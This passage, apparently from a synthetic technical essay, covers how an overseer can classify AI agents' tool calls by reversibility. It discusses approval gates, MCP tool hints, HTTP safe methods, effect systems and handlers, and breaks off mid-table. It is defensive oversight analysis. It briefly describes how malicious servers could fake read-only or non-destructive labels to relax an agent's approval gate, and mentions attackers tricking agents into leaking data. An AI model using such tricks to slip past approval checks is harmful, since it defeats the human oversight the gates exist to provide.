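# Classifying the Side Effects of AI Agents' Tool Calls by Reversibility

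## What tool calls change, and why an overseer sorts them

An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools, which are programs outside the model that look up records, run code, send messages or move money. Definitions vary. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, uses a broad definition that covers any AI system whose tools let it take actions. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes the mechanism in more detail. A developer gives a model tools and written instructions and runs it in a loop. The model picks a tool, reads the result and picks again until it finishes or reaches a limit.

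A tool call is one request from the agent to one of these programs, and it contains little more than a name and arguments. In an example from Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the name is `get_weather`, the only argument is the location "New York", and the answer is a short text giving 72°F and partial cloud. *Tools* is part of the specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used open standard for connecting language models to outside systems. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* compares MCP to USB-C.

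Under MCP, a model calls tools through a client, the application that hosts the agent. The client gets a list of available tools from a server, and the model selects one. The client then sends the request to the server and returns the result to the model. Because every call passes through the client, the client can stop a call before it runs. A check at this point is called a gate, and it can allow the call, block it or refer it to a person.

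The client's developer decides how to design the gate. The Model Context Protocol specification describes tools as "model-controlled", so the model may call them based on its own reading of the task. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to refuse a call. The gate can use the tool's name, its description and the call's arguments. Sometimes it also has one or more of the protocol's four optional hints, which the tool's author uses to label the tool as, for example, read-only or destructive.

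A weather lookup only returns a result, but many tool calls also change something. Programmers call any such change a side effect, even when it is intended. For example, moving money is a side effect of a refund tool, although it is the tool's whole purpose.

### Closing an account

Suppose a customer with 100 dollars of credit asks a company to close their account, and the company leaves the job to an agent. The agent makes five calls:

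1. `read_record` fetches the customer's name, email address, card details, account status and balance.
2. `suspend_account` changes the status from active to suspended, so that nobody can place new orders.
3. `issue_refund` pays the 100 dollars to the customer's card.
4. `send_notice` emails the customer to confirm the closure.
5. `delete_record` removes the customer's entry from the database.

Agents of this kind are common. OpenAI's guide describes a customer-service agent that tracks orders and starts refunds, and it lists cancelling orders and issuing large refunds among the actions a human should oversee until people have some confidence in the agent. But the client receives all five calls in much the same format, as a name and perhaps a customer number, and nothing in that format distinguishes the call that only reads the record from the one that destroys it.

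### Why not ask about every call?

The safest gate would ask a person before every tool call. Closing one account would take five prompts, which is tolerable. A company that closes a thousand accounts a day would face five thousand prompts, and at ten seconds each they would take one person nearly fourteen hours. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), says that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows "becomes impractical at scale".

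Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and in 67% on the most complex ones. It explains that approving each step becomes less practical as the steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to give the agent more autonomy anyway. Approval prompts also become less useful with repetition. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

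So an overseer has to sort calls into those that may run unattended and those that must wait. Reversibility is a natural property to sort by because it determines when review has to happen. A reviewer can look for a mistake after the call runs if someone can still undo it, but otherwise the only useful review comes before. Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters. With a reversible call, the overseer can still intervene after it runs.

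IMDA describes how Dayos, an enterprise software company, applies this principle to its internal IT support. Dayos scored each type of support ticket on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo the action, and whether a human could realistically review each step. About 60% of tickets, including password resets and access requests, fell into a tier the company rates as low in severity and fully reversible. The agent resolves these with the user who raised the ticket, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. For another 30%, the agent may diagnose the problem but needs an engineer's approval to act. It does not work on the remaining 10%, such as production deployments.

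The label "fully reversible" is somewhat questionable here. Dayos can withdraw access that the agent granted in error, but that doesn't undo the disclosure of anything the wrong person read before the audit.

Irreversible calls also seem to be rare, so a gate that singles them out would probably add little overhead. In Anthropic's sample of 998,481 tool calls, 0.8% appeared irreversible, or about 8,000 calls. That figure is uncertain because a Claude model judged each call from that call's context alone and could not tell real actions from tests. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where version control makes many mistakes easy to undo, so the share may well be higher in a refund department.

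### Reversibility, severity, authorization and error

Reversibility is one of several things an overseer might want to know about a call. Suppose the agent confuses two customers with similar names and closes the wrong account. The likelihood of that mistake depends on the agent and the task. Severity is how much harm follows, authorization is whether anyone had permitted the agent to make the call, and reversibility is whether the company can undo the closure.

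Whether an action can be undone is a separate question from how much harm it does or whether anyone authorized it. The company can lift a mistaken suspension immediately, but a shop that orders its stock through the account may lose a day's trade before anyone notices. A notice sent by mistake can't be unsent, though an apology the same afternoon will probably settle the matter. When a customer asks for an account to be closed, they have explicitly authorized the deletion, but the company still can't recover the record if a tax inspector asks for it next year.

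Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose a set of reversibility classes for agent actions. They insist that reversibility be judged separately from severity and authorization, and not replace either. They point out that permission to call a tool does not establish that anyone can undo a mistake made with it, and that an action may cause delays or hurt people before a later step can compensate for it.

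In practice, reversibility is not always assessed separately from other factors. IMDA separates likelihood from impact but treats reversibility as part of impact, along with factors such as access to sensitive data. OpenAI's guide lists reversibility, write access, account permissions and financial impact as separate factors, which developers then combine into one rating of low, medium or high. In its study of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic had a model grade harm from 0 to 10. A fully reversible action inside the local workspace scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company scored 10. This scale combines how bad the harm is with how hard it is to reverse. A second scale recorded how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

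Severity and reversibility call for different precautions, and a scale that merges them hides this. The case for merging is reasonable, since a gate has to reach one decision and repairable damage is usually less bad than permanent damage. But a severe, reversible call needs an alarm and somebody on duty who can undo it, while a trivial, irreversible call needs neither, and a prompt about it uses up attention. A middling score on a merged scale would treat both alike. Dayos asked about severity and reversibility separately, but its tiers run from "low severity, fully reversible" to "high severity, limited reversibility", which leaves no obvious place for a ticket that is severe but reversible, or trivial but irreversible.

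### Calls as functions on states

Terms like "undo" and "safe to repeat" are vague enough to cause mistakes, but a little notation makes them more precise. Let *s* be the state of the part of the world the overseer cares about, and *a*(*s*) the state after call *a* has run. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) also defines its classes of agent action by what each action does to the state of the world. Suppose an account has a balance of 100 and there are two possible calls, "add 10" and "set to 0".

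| Property | Condition | "Add 10" | "Set to 0" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | *a*(*s*) = *s* for every *s* | No: 100 becomes 110 | No: 100 becomes 0 |
| Idempotent | *a*(*a*(*s*)) = *a*(*s*) for every *s* | No: 110, then 120 | Yes: 0, then still 0 |
| Has an inverse | some call *b* gives *b*(*a*(*s*)) = *s* for every *s* | Yes: "subtract 10" | No: any balance could lie behind the 0 |
| Commutes with *b* | *a*(*b*(*s*)) = *b*(*a*(*s*)) for every *s* | Not with "set to 0": adding first leaves 0 | Not with "add 10": setting first leaves 10 |

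The missing inverse in the last column is the most important entry for an overseer. An account that held 100 and an account that held 250 both hold 0 after the call, so the original balance can't be recovered from the final state alone. "Set to 100" can restore the first account, but only if a person or program saved that number before the call ran.

Every read-only call is idempotent, because repeating a call that changes nothing still changes nothing. But some idempotent calls do change things, as "set to 0" does. Zhai and colleagues blur this distinction. They call actions that do not modify the world, such as reading a file, "idempotent", but they write the condition as the equation in the table's second row, which "set to 0" also satisfies. A gate that applied the equation literally would classify overwriting a balance as an action that, by their account, never needs rollback.

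Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, avoid the problem by recording idempotence separately from the kind of effect. Among their simulated tools, cancelling an order is idempotent but irreversible. Creating a calendar event can be corrected later, but repeating the call creates a second event. A client can use idempotence to judge whether a retry is harmless, but not whether the first attempt was.

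The account-closing calls fit the model. `read_record` is read-only. `issue_refund` behaves like "add 10", since a second call pays the customer another 100 dollars. Its arithmetical inverse is a 100-dollar charge to the customer's card, which the company may have no right to make. `delete_record` behaves like "set to 0" because repeating it changes nothing further, and the record can't be restored without a saved copy. It also doesn't commute with `issue_refund` if the refund tool looks up the card number in the record.

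`suspend_account` also has no strict inverse, even though the company can reactivate the account. The call sets the status to "suspended" whatever it was before, so if the fraud team had already suspended the account, reactivating it would not restore the state it was in before the agent's call. Reactivation works as an undo in the example only because the account was active, as `read_record` showed. Zhai and colleagues list setting and unsetting a flag as exactly reversible, but their equation likewise holds only when the flag was unset to begin with.

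The classification of the remaining call, `send_notice`, depends on what *s* includes. If the state covers only the company's own mailbox, the call adds a message to the sent folder, and deleting that message fully restores the earlier state. Kovalenko and Redchych still class sending an email as destructive, because the recipients have read it. Waghmare and Sufi likewise rate the intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. Zhai and colleagues put a sent email one step lower, among actions that a later action can compensate for, since the sender can follow it with a correction. The same call can therefore fall into different classes, depending on what the classifier includes in the state and what it accepts as a repair. The notation cannot settle either choice, but anyone who uses it has to make both explicitly.

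### Two older bodies of research

Computer scientists have worked on both halves of this problem for decades. Effect systems, from programming language research, extend a program's types to record what code may do, such as which data it may read or write, as well as what it returns. Kovalenko and Redchych apply the idea to tool calls and trace it to work by Lucassen and Gifford in 1988. Transaction theory, from database research, deals with how to make a group of operations take effect completely or not at all, and how to recover when a long series of them stops halfway. Zhai and colleagues relate their classes to the saga, a concept from transaction theory that Garcia-Molina and Salem described in 1987.

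Tool authors now attach informal labels to their tools. The question is whether these two fields can give an overseer a better classification, one that states which changes somebody can undo, who has the means and authority to undo them, and what happens when an agent chains several calls together. The caller usually cannot see the code behind a tool, and in that case any classification of the tool rests on somebody's word or on what outsiders can observe.

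## The four hints now in use

The Model Context Protocol introduced its four optional hints in March 2025. Each is a true-or-false field that the client receives with the list of tools. The definitions below come from the protocol's schema. The last column gives examples, from a March 2026 post on the protocol's blog, of what a client might do with each hint.

| Hint | If true | If false | Default | What a client might do if true |
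|---|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | It may modify it | False | Skip the confirmation prompt |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive updates | It makes only additive updates | True | Show a warning before the call |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect | Repeating it may have one | False | Retry after a failure |
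| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with an open world of outside entities, as web search does | Its domain is closed, like that of a memory tool | True | Check the output for untrusted content |

The defaults describe the worst case. A client that follows them assumes that an unlabelled tool changes things, may destroy data, isn't safe to repeat and reaches outside parties.

`destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` apply only to tools that change something, so a client should ignore them on a read-only tool. Without this rule, a tool whose author set only `readOnlyHint: true` would be described as both read-only and possibly destructive, because `destructiveHint` defaults to true. It would also be described as non-idempotent, because `idempotentHint` defaults to false, even though every read-only call is idempotent. Four true-or-false fields allow 16 combinations, but the eight with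 `readOnlyHint: true` reduce to two, which leaves ten distinct descriptions.

The schema doesn't define "environment", which plays the same role here as the state *s* in the equations above. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, the documentation for the protocol's C# library, defines a read-only tool more strictly, as one that creates, updates or deletes no data "in any system". If the company logs every access to a customer's record, as many do, `read_record` isn't read-only by the C# wording, although an author could reasonably call it read-only by the schema's.

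### Labelling the account closure

An author who followed the schema would probably label the five account-closing calls like this:

| Call | Read-only | Destructive | Idempotent | Open-world | What the labels leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_record` | True | No meaning | No meaning | False | The agent now has the customer's card details |
| `suspend_account` | False | True | True | False | The company can lift the suspension |
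| `issue_refund` | False | False | False | True | Whether the company can get the money back |
| `send_notice` | False | False | False | True | The company can't recall the email |
| `delete_record` | False | True | True | False | Whether anybody kept a copy |

The suspension and the deletion get identical labels because each replaces or removes existing data and repeating either has no further effect. However, only the deletion requires a saved copy to undo. The refund and the notice also have the same labels as each other.

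The protocol's distinction between "destructive" and "additive" updates doesn't depend on whether anyone can undo the change. An additive update creates something new and leaves existing data alone. Sending an email is additive in this sense, even though the sender can't take it back. (Kovalenko and Redchych also have a "destructive" class, but theirs includes sent email.) Overwriting a file is destructive, even if version control keeps every earlier version.

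So a gate that requires human approval only for destructive calls would stop the suspension, which is easy to lift, and let the refund and the notice through. Its developer could also require approval for every open-world call that isn't read-only. That would catch the refund and the notice, but four of the five calls would then need approval, and `readOnlyHint` alone could have produced the same result.

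Authors also interpret the hints differently. The documentation for Nuxt, a web framework, labels a sample MCP update tool as non-destructive. By the schema's definition, this is wrong for any update that replaces an old value, as `suspend_account` does. Nuxt's samples also mark tools that create, update and delete records as closed-world, whereas *Tool Annotations*, from the sales software company Outreach, marks all of the company's tools as open-world because they reach its backend. The protocol's maintainers acknowledge that "external" is ambiguous and, depending on where the server runs, might mean anything outside a corporate network or anything beyond the local machine.

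Another limitation is that a hint applies to a whole tool, even though the tool's effects can vary from call to call. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* lists a tool called `execute_sql`, which runs any database query, so the same label has to cover both looking up a row and deleting it. Google addresses this by providing a separate tool, `execute_sql_readonly`, and advises using it where possible.

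Even a correct label carries little information. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) catalogues ways that agents' workflows can leave the outside world inconsistent, and compares the hints with what a client would need to prevent them. It finds that no hint covers whether a call took effect, how to compensate for it, or whether it commutes with another call. `idempotentHint` comes closest to being useful, but it doesn't provide an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a service recognise a repeated request. A refund tool that accepts such a key can avoid paying twice, but it can declare the key only among its own parameters, so a client has to learn about the key separately for each tool.

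### The case for simple labels

The hints have considerable advantages. An author can fill in all four in a minute without knowing transaction theory, or leave them out and still publish the server. If the author forgets one, a cautious client shows an unnecessary prompt, which is much better than losing a record.

In February 2025, *[proposal] Add sensitive flag for the Tool* (bilby91, 2025) suggested a different design, with a single "sensitive" flag that would require a client to ask for confirmation. Its author's company had been using written instructions to make a model ask before sensitive operations, but the model sometimes didn't. Under the proposal, a tool without the flag would have counted as non-sensitive, so a tool developer who forgot the flag would have removed the confirmation prompt.

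Each hint also corresponds to a decision that a client can make, and the maintainers ask the same of any new hint. Jonathan Hefner, a maintainer, objected to an early draft of a larger set of labels because he couldn't see how a client would behave differently with them. His objection is a fair challenge to any finer classification of reversibility. Separating compensable calls from irreversible ones is worthwhile only if a gate treats them differently, for example by letting a compensable call run once the client has confirmed that the compensating tool is available.

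Hints that aren't fully reliable can still be useful if a client combines them with other evidence. For example, a client might block open-world tools in any session that has read private data, and check each server's hints against what it already knows about that server.

According to the same blog post, many servers ship without hints, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults. No MCP client let users filter tools by hint or showed the hints in its approval prompts. The nearest equivalent in production was a read-only mode in GitHub's server, which about 17% of users had turned on. Before a change in May 2026, only one of the 18 tools on the protocol's own server for demonstrating features to developers was labelled (olaservo, 2026, *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message*).

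### Can a client believe the label?

The people who designed the hints disagreed from the start about untrusted hints. Justin Spahr-Summers, a co-creator of the protocol, said during the review that the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered what a client could do with it otherwise. Basil Hosmer, the Anthropic engineer who drafted the proposal, thought clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even a tool's display title.

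As a compromise, the Model Context Protocol specification calls every annotation a hint, requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and lets each client decide how much weight to give them. Its page on tools doesn't define what makes a server trusted. The maintainers report that most clients treat any installed server as trusted, so a server the user just found online may be trusted as much as one run by the user's own company.

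The defaults strengthen Spahr-Summers's doubt. They already describe the worst case, so `destructiveHint: true` gives a cautious client no new information. A hint adds information only when it departs from its default, and each such departure (read-only, non-destructive, idempotent or closed-world) is a reason to relax a check. These are the labels a malicious server would fake. Hints from an untrusted server are therefore useless to a client that applies the defaults properly, though hints from a trusted server can spare the user many prompts.

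Malice isn't the only risk, since an honest author can also get a label wrong.

### Safe methods and the Google Web Accelerator

The web has used similar labels for decades. Every request under HTTP, the web's protocol, names a method, such as GET to fetch a page, POST to submit data or DELETE to remove something. The current standard, RFC 9110, classifies GET as "safe", which means the client asks for no change. It classifies DELETE as idempotent but not safe, and POST as neither. One purpose of the safe category is to let automated programs fetch pages in advance without causing harm.

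"Safe" here is weaker than read-only in the sense of *a*(*s*) = *s*. The programmer Ian Bicking quotes a passage from the older standard, RFC 2616, which allows a server to produce side effects in response to a GET. The GET still counts as safe because the user didn't request those effects and so isn't accountable for them. A page that counts its visitors is therefore safe, although each visit changes the count. To show how safe differs from idempotent, Bicking compares a link that moves an item up one place, which isn't idempotent, with one that moves it to position three, which is idempotent, though neither is safe.

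In May 2005 Google released Web Accelerator, which sped up browsing by fetching the pages behind links before the user clicked on them. This was harmless as long as websites followed the rule about GET. But some web applications, including Backpack and Basecamp from 37signals, used ordinary links for actions. Jason Fried warned in *Google Web Accelerator* (2005) that the program was in effect clicking every link on the page, including those that read "delete this". The applications asked "Are you sure?" using a script in the web page, which the accelerator ignored, according to Fried's account in Gruber (2005). eWeek reported that a few users complained about deleted accounts, and 37signals began to block the program.

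Developers argued over who was to blame. Sivonen (2005) held that the accelerator worked correctly and that any application that changed data in response to a GET was broken. But the standard, as quoted in *Google Web Accelerator Debate*, said only that GET "SHOULD NOT" have the significance of an action other than retrieval. Simon Willison pointed out in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs* (2005) that this phrase allows for valid exceptions in internet standards. David Heinemeier Hansson, Backpack's developer, conceded in a post titled *Google* that POST was the better method for changing data, and said Backpack had already switched. But he thought developers had used GET because HTML made POST awkward.

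Besides checking the method, the accelerator was already leaving out encrypted pages in May 2005, according to eWeek. In October 2005 it also skipped any link with a question mark in its address, according to a message quoted in Prodoehl's *Google Web Accelerator* (2005).

A client that automatically approves every tool labelled read-only relies on the labels being correct, much as the accelerator did. The protocol's defaults do improve on the web's. An ordinary link uses GET, so web developers could apply the "safe" label without thinking about it, but a tool whose author sets no hints triggers a prompt. Every call also has to pass through the approval check in the client, unlike a check in a web page, which an automated program can ignore. But neither the defaults nor the client's check protects against a wrong label, and old mistakes can carry over. Some programs that convert web services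 into MCP tools derive the hints from the HTTP method, so a service that still deletes on GET would become a tool labelled read-only.

### Hints, contracts and proposed additions

The protocol's maintainers have proposed testing each new annotation by asking whether it is a hint or a contract. A hint informs a decision and should remain useful even if some servers set it incorrectly. An annotation that is useful only when it is true is a contract, and another part of the system should enforce it, such as the authorization layer or the software that runs the tool.

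`readOnlyHint` doesn't clearly pass this test. Its suggested use is to skip the confirmation prompt, so if the hint is false, the client may run a deletion that no one has confirmed. This may be an acceptable risk when the same company runs both the client and the server. Otherwise, it is safer to give the tool a read-only database login, which prevents changes to that database even if the hint is false.

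In March 2026 the maintainers counted five open proposals for new annotations or closely related features. The most developed, by authors at GitHub and OpenAI, would mark data as sensitive or untrusted. Others would add hints for secrets and unsafe output. Much of this work concerns an attacker who tricks an agent into leaking data, a risk that depends on which tools the agent has in the same session. The Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* set up an interest group in April 2026 to consider the proposals together. The group can make recommendations but can't change the specification. Its open questions include whether annotations should be able to change between calls, and whether a few well-defined hints are better than a richer vocabulary.

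*SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025), a draft in the charter by Sam Morrow of GitHub, addresses the problem of tools like `execute_sql`. It gives the example of a `manage_files` tool that has to carry a destructive label even when the agent only wants to read a file. As a result, users see needless prompts, and models may avoid the tool. Under the proposal, a client could send the server its intended arguments before making the call, and the server would return labels for that operation. Clients that skip this step would still have the fixed labels, which describe the worst case.

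This would bring the labels much closer to the functions on states described earlier, because a tool has a definite effect only when it is called with specific arguments. It wouldn't settle whether the client can trust the labels, since the more precise label comes from the same server. One reviewer also asked what a client should do if the server's answer changes the tool's list of parameters, which could invalidate the arguments the client has just sent.

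The four hints themselves haven't changed so far. The Model Context Protocol Python library, which covers the revision of 28 July 2026, defines them with the same meanings and defaults as the previous revision, Model Context Protocol (2025). None of the revisions listed in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* changes them, nor do the few changes that Model Context Protocol has recorded for the next release.

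The July revision made the idempotency hint more important. Under the older rules, a client that lost its connection partway through a response could resume the response. Now the request is lost, and the client has to send it again as a new request. Repeating the call is harmless for `read_record`, but for `issue_refund` it could mean a second payment.

### What tool authors declare

Trofimov and Novikov measured how authors use the hints. Their snapshot of the official MCP registry, taken on 27 July 2026, listed 18,688 distinct servers. About half had no remote address, and they left these out because examining them would have meant running their code. They requested tool lists from the other 9,234 servers. At least one tool came back from 4,838 of them, and nearly all the rest failed to connect. The resulting sample contained 98,291 tools, with a median of 11 per server.

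74.0% of the tools carry at least one hint, but much of that share comes from one publisher, Pipeworx, which supplies 44,227 of the tools (45.0%) and sets all four hints on every one. Trofimov and Novikov therefore report the main figures with and without Pipeworx's tools.

| Share of tools | All tools | Without the largest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| No hints at all | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| All four hints | 61.7% | 30.3% |
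| Labelled read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world | 39.9% | 7.3% |
| `destructiveHint` set on a read-only tool, where it means nothing | 52.8% | 26.0% |
| `destructiveHint` set on a tool that is not read-only | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| `destructiveHint: true` on a tool that is not read-only | 3.1% | 3.2% |

In the second column, which is probably a better guide to what authors generally do, nearly half the tools have no labels. The figures for `destructiveHint`, the hint most directly about risk, vary little by publisher. Authors set it on 65.8% of all tools, but mostly on read-only ones, where it is irrelevant, and it applies to only 12.9%.

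Authors who label their tools make some distinctions between them. Among servers with several tools and at least one hint, 76.7% use more than one combination of labels. But across all servers that use hints, a server's most common combination typically covers about four-fifths of its tools.

The sample has limits that matter for oversight. It leaves out servers that run only on a user's own machine, which may well include many tools that edit local files. It also covers tools rather than calls, so an unused tool counts the same as one that agents call constantly. The researchers don't infer what developers intended, since a field may be present without anyone having chosen its value.

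Where `destructiveHint` applies, about three-quarters of the labels mark the tool as non-destructive, so a client might drop its warning for roughly 9,600 tools. Some of those labels may be wrong in the same way as Nuxt's sample, but Trofimov and Novikov called none of the tools, so we can't tell from the census how many are correct.

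## How effect systems describe what a program may do

An effect system derives a description of what a program may do from the program's text, whereas a hint is something a tool's author writes and nobody has to check. David Gifford and John Lucassen of MIT introduced effect systems in 1986 and published a more general version in 1988. Lucassen's *Types and Effects* (1987) sets out the full system for a small programming language called MFX.

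A type describes the value an expression returns. For example, `2 + 3` has the type "integer", and a type checker can establish this without running anything. An effect system adds a description of what the expression may do to memory while it runs. The usual notation is *e* : *T* ! *E*, meaning "expression *e* has type *T* and effect *E*".

Lucassen wanted compilers to find parts of a program that could safely run at the same time. Existing methods needed a call graph, a map of which routine calls which. But many languages let a program pass routines around like any other value, so nobody can draw the full graph before the program runs. Lucassen had programmers declare a routine's effect where the compiler could not infer it, and had the compiler check the declarations. Agents pose much the same difficulty because nobody knows in advance which tools an agent will call. An overseer therefore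 can't work from a plan and needs a description attached to each tool.

### Regions

An effect in MFX has a sort and an extent. The sort is ALLOC (create a new memory cell), READ or WRITE, and the extent is the part of memory concerned. The 1986 paper had only a small, fixed set of effect classes, similar to today's hints. For example, `destructiveHint: true` means that a tool may destroy something, but doesn't specify what.

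Lucassen's thesis introduces regions to express the extent of an effect. A region is a set of memory cells that the programmer groups under a name, and it can be as large as the whole memory or as small as one cell. Lucassen chose regions after finding problems with memory addresses, variable names and data types. Addresses are unknown until the program runs, and two variable names can refer to the same cell. Data types can overlap too, because a program may store a table as an array, so a write to the "table" also changes an "array".

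An expression's effect is a set of such pairs, for example {READ *accounts*, WRITE *audit*}. An expression that does none of these things has the empty effect, called PURE.

### The effect of a three-line program

Suppose `balance` is a cell in the region *accounts*, `log` is a cell in the region *audit*, and both hold integers. This program empties an account and records what was in it:

```
old = get(balance)
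set(balance, 0)
set(log, old)
```

The effect of an expression is the union of the effects of the parts it evaluates and whatever the outermost operation adds.

1. In the first line, mentioning the variable `balance` is PURE. Its type is "reference to an integer in *accounts*", so the checker knows which region `get` will read. The line has type integer and effect {READ *accounts*}.
2. In the second line, `balance` and `0` are both PURE, and `set` adds a write. The line returns no useful value, and its effect is {WRITE *accounts*}.
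3. In the third line, `log` and `old` are PURE, and `set` adds {WRITE *audit*}.
4. The whole program runs the lines in sequence, so its effect is their union: {READ *accounts*, WRITE *accounts*, WRITE *audit*}.

The answer would be the same if the second line ran only when the balance was positive. Effects in the thesis can't depend on values known only at run time, so the rule for conditionals counts both branches, which Lucassen calls "rather conservative". For the same reason, this system would describe the database tool `execute_sql` no more precisely than the hints do.

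### Subeffects, polymorphism and masking

One effect is a subeffect of another if the first is a subset of the second, so {READ *accounts*} is a subeffect of {READ *accounts*, WRITE *accounts*}, and PURE is a subeffect of everything. The checker accepts a routine wherever the program allows that routine's effect or a larger one. A gate could similarly check whether a program's effect is a subeffect of what the agent is allowed to do. If an unattended agent may read any account but write only to the audit log, the gate would stop the three-line program because its effect includes WRITE *accounts*.

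Defining a routine does not affect memory, but calling it may. Lucassen therefore records the effect of a routine's body in the routine's type, as a "latent" effect, and adds it to the caller's effect at the point of the call. Similarly, having `delete_record` in an agent's list of tools does no harm unless the agent calls it.

Some routines have no fixed effect because they run another routine supplied by the caller. One example in the thesis is a routine that applies another routine, *f*, twice. With effect polymorphism, its type can specify that the combination has the same latent effect as *f*, whatever that effect is. This would suit a scheduling tool that runs other tools. A fixed label would have to cover the worst effect of any tool the scheduler might run, whereas a polymorphic label would give the scheduler the effect of the tool it was about to run.

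The example also shows a weakness of the effects in MFX, which do not record how often something happens. The derived effect is the union of *E* with itself, which is *E*. Applied to `issue_refund`, the combination would be assigned the same effect as a single refund, although it pays the customer twice. The effects also do not record the order in which things happen, though some later systems do track order.

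Masking removes effects that code outside an expression cannot observe. In one of Lucassen's examples, an expression creates a cell in a private region, writes to it, reads it and returns the contents, yet the expression as a whole is PURE. The checker masks these effects only if the private region does not appear in the type of the result or of anything the expression uses from its surroundings.

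This would help with the word "environment", which the MCP schema leaves undefined. A tool that writes a temporary file and deletes it before returning could count as read-only if nobody else can open the file, but a tool that adds to an access log could not, because an auditor can read the log. Lucassen also discusses "benevolent" side effects, which a programmer would like to leave out of the description because they are harmless. But the compiler may need information about them, and Lucassen concludes that it seems difficult to mask them in a way a machine could verify.

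A tool whose code is unknown would need a catch-all effect covering every region. Lucassen considered one but left it out, because the checker would have had to stop anything with that effect from crossing the boundary of a private region, making the catch-all much less useful. The cautious defaults of the four hints are a crude version of this catch-all effect.

Writing all these declarations is tedious. Talpin and Jouvelot's *Polymorphic type region and effect inference* describes how to determine types and effects automatically. The approach is still in use. According to Elsman (2024), region inference, which tracks a program's memory effects, builds on the 1988 work.

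### What soundness promises

A sound analysis never reports an effect as absent when it can occur. Lucassen states this as a proposition about programs that pass the checker. Suppose the checker gives a program the effect {ALLOC *A*, READ *R*, WRITE *W*}. Then at every step of its execution:

- every cell that it allocates belongs to *A*,
- every cell that it reads belongs to *R*, and
- every cell that it writes belongs to *W*.

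Lucassen outlines the proof, which relies on two facts. The effect of the whole program always includes the effect of whichever part is running, and each basic operation that touches memory has a matching effect. When a program has private regions, the guarantee covers only the regions that the surrounding code can still use.

An effect system guarantees that a program does nothing beyond its listed effects, but not that it does everything listed. A program with the effect WRITE *accounts* may never write to an account, so a gate that relies on effects will sometimes stop harmless programs. This is a nuisance, but for an overseer it is better than letting harmful programs through.

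The proof's assumptions about primitive operations are a more serious limit. MFX programs access memory only through three primitives, which create, read and write a cell, and the thesis defines exactly what each one does. A tool is also a primitive to the agent or script that calls it. If the tool's author declares that `delete_record` only reads the customer database, the checker will apply every rule correctly and still derive an effect that omits the write.

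An effect system can therefore extend the declarations of individual tools to the scripts and plans that combine them, but it cannot establish that those declarations are true. An overseer still has less to take on trust, since a thousand scripts may use the same ten tools. But MFX has three primitives, which anyone can inspect, while the servers in the MCP registry offer tens of thousands of tools. Even where the source code is available, practical languages tend to have ways around the checker, which related approaches, such as tracking capabilities in Scala, also have to deal with.

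### The overseer as a handler

In the early 2000s, Gordon Plotkin and John Power proposed another approach, which describes an effect by the operations that cause it and the equations those operations satisfy. For example, one equation for memory is that setting a cell to 5 and then to 7 has the same result as setting it only to 7. Effects described this way are called algebraic effects.

In 2009 Plotkin and Matija Pretnar added handlers, which generalise the exception handlers in languages such as Java. When a program reaches an operation, it pauses and passes the surrounding handler the operation's name, its arguments and a continuation, which is the rest of the program. The handler can resume the program with a result immediately, do so later, or discard the continuation, as an exception handler normally does.

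This is close to how an agent works already. The model produces a tool call and stops. The client now has the tool's name, its arguments and the conversation so far, and the conversation works as the continuation, because the client can add a result to it and run the model again. So an overseer can be modelled as a handler with a choice of responses. For `issue_refund` they might be:

| Response | What the handler does | What the agent receives | The 100 dollars |
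|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Sends the call to the payment service | The service's answer | Leave the company |
| Delay | Stores the paused conversation until a person decides | Nothing yet | Stay |
| Simulate | Works out a plausible answer without contacting the service | The simulated answer | Stay |
| Refuse | Returns an error or ends the run | An error, or nothing | Stay |

This model is useful because it separates what the agent asks for from what the request does. A company could run the same agent under a handler that simulates every call, then one that delays all refunds, and finally one that delays only large refunds. Handlers can also be nested. An inner handler might enforce a spending limit and pass everything else to an outer handler that asks a person.

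If the handler simulates `suspend_account`, a later `read_record` has to show the account as suspended, although the real account is still active. The handler therefore has to keep a simulated copy of the state and apply every later call to it. If the handler delays a call instead, the real state can change while the agent waits. For example, the customer may have cancelled the card by the time a person approves the refund.

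A handler can also resume the same continuation more than once. A client could save the conversation, let the agent try one approach, and then return to the saved point to try another. This restores the agent's earlier state but does not undo the effects of its tool calls. If the first attempt paid a refund, the money is already gone when the second begins, and the restored conversation has no record of the payment.

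Finally, a handler controls only the requests that reach it. It can't control what the payment service does after receiving a request, and a tool that runs arbitrary commands can hide many operations behind one request.

### Footprints in EffectWorld

A handler needs some basis for choosing a response. Kovalenko and Redchych provide one in EffectWorld, a simulated environment in which every tool declares its effects. It has 18 tools for office work, such as managing a calendar and email, and 17 for an online shop. A tool's declaration includes one of four effects, and each effect implies a rule for the agent:

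| Effect | Meaning | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Computes a result from the arguments alone | Turn "next Friday" into a date | Don't call it for a value already known |
| Read | Looks at the state without changing it | List emails | Don't repeat it unless a write came in between |
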